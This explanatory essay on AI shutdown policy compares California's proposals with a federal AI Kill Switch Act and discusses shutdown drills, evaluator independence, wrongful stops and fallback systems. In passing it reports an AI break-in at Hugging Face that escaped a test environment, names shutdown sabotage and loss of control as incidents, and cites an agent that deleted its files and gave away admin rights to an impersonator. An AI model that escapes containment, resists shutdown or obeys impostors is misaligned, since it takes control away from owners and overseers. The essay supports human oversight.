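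In July, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off particular users and shut the system down. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. According to Perez, Congress had enacted no such law by October.

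| | California's recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| When officials could order a stop | When there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | After an incident such as 10 deaths, 100 million dollars in damage, sabotage of a shutdown, or loss of control |
| What they could order | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat | Action in proportion to the incident |
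| How a company could object | It could ask a court to suspend the order | It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order |

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the limits on California's power. The main difference is that California could act before any incident, while the federal government would first have to determine that one had occurred. The federal definition of an incident narrows this difference because it includes loss of control that has not yet hurt anyone.

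The federal bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began as a test but left the test environment, so it is unclear whether the government could have ordered a stop. Neither proposal would let a developer halt copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

### Testing the switch

An off switch for an AI system needs regular testing as much as a machine's does, so a law that requires the switch should also require the tests. California's September order asked the experts to consider ongoing checks by an independent organization, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The federal bill requires an audit after an emergency order but does not itself require regular drills, though the government could set voluntary standards.

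Drills are quick for a system like Control Room. Testers could start 300 harmless jobs and stop them one after another in about three hours. If every stop worked, they could use the rule of three to estimate that the failure rate was below 1 percent under those conditions. The drills would not show whether the system still works during a cyberattack, or whether staff would recognize which job to stop. CIOL reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room.

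Testing the shutdown of a public service is harder because every full test interrupts its customers. A company could stop one data center at a time, but this might miss a fault that appears only when it tries to stop them all at once.

It also matters who pays the testers. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California's senate that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. The November report suggests that the state license evaluators and consider assigning them to companies. This would remove some of the pressure, though the evaluators would still need access to the companies' systems and enough expertise to test them.

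### Wrongful stops and missing ones

An off switch for a major service also gives power to whoever controls it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored worldwide access on 1 July, after adding a filter against the method. Perez describes this as a dispute over who should decide and on what evidence. Outsiders hadn't seen the evidence, so they couldn't tell whether the order was a sensible precaution or an abuse of power. That is a good reason to require officials to justify such orders to a court.

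People without authority can also misuse a stop command. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs a reliable check on who is giving it.

Requiring two people to approve a stop would make misuse less likely but the stop less dependable. Suppose each official wrongly approves one unjustified request in 100 and is unreachable in 5 percent of emergencies. If their errors are independent, two officials would wrongly approve only one request in 10,000, but at least one of them would be unreachable in nearly 10 percent of emergencies. This trade-off is worthwhile for shutting down a service that millions of people use. For pausing a single research job, letting any one of several people do it makes more sense, since a mistaken pause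 does little harm.

Even a simple stop button can fail because nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Pressing the button required no permission or expertise. Someone deciding whether to shut down a large AI service would have much less certain evidence and much more to lose by being wrong.

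Preparing for a shutdown makes it reasonable to shut a service down earlier, on weaker evidence. Suppose a one-day shutdown would cost users 50 million dollars, and the harm the service might otherwise cause would cost 5 billion. If money were the only consideration, the shutdown would be justified when the probability of that harm is above 1 percent. If users had a fallback that reduced the cost of the shutdown to 5 million dollars, the threshold would fall to 0.1 percent.

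A hospital that schedules its nurses with a language model could keep a conventional scheduling program ready and practice using it. The federal bill would have the government consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is easier to switch to because it works in much the same way, but it may therefore have the same fault that required the shutdown.
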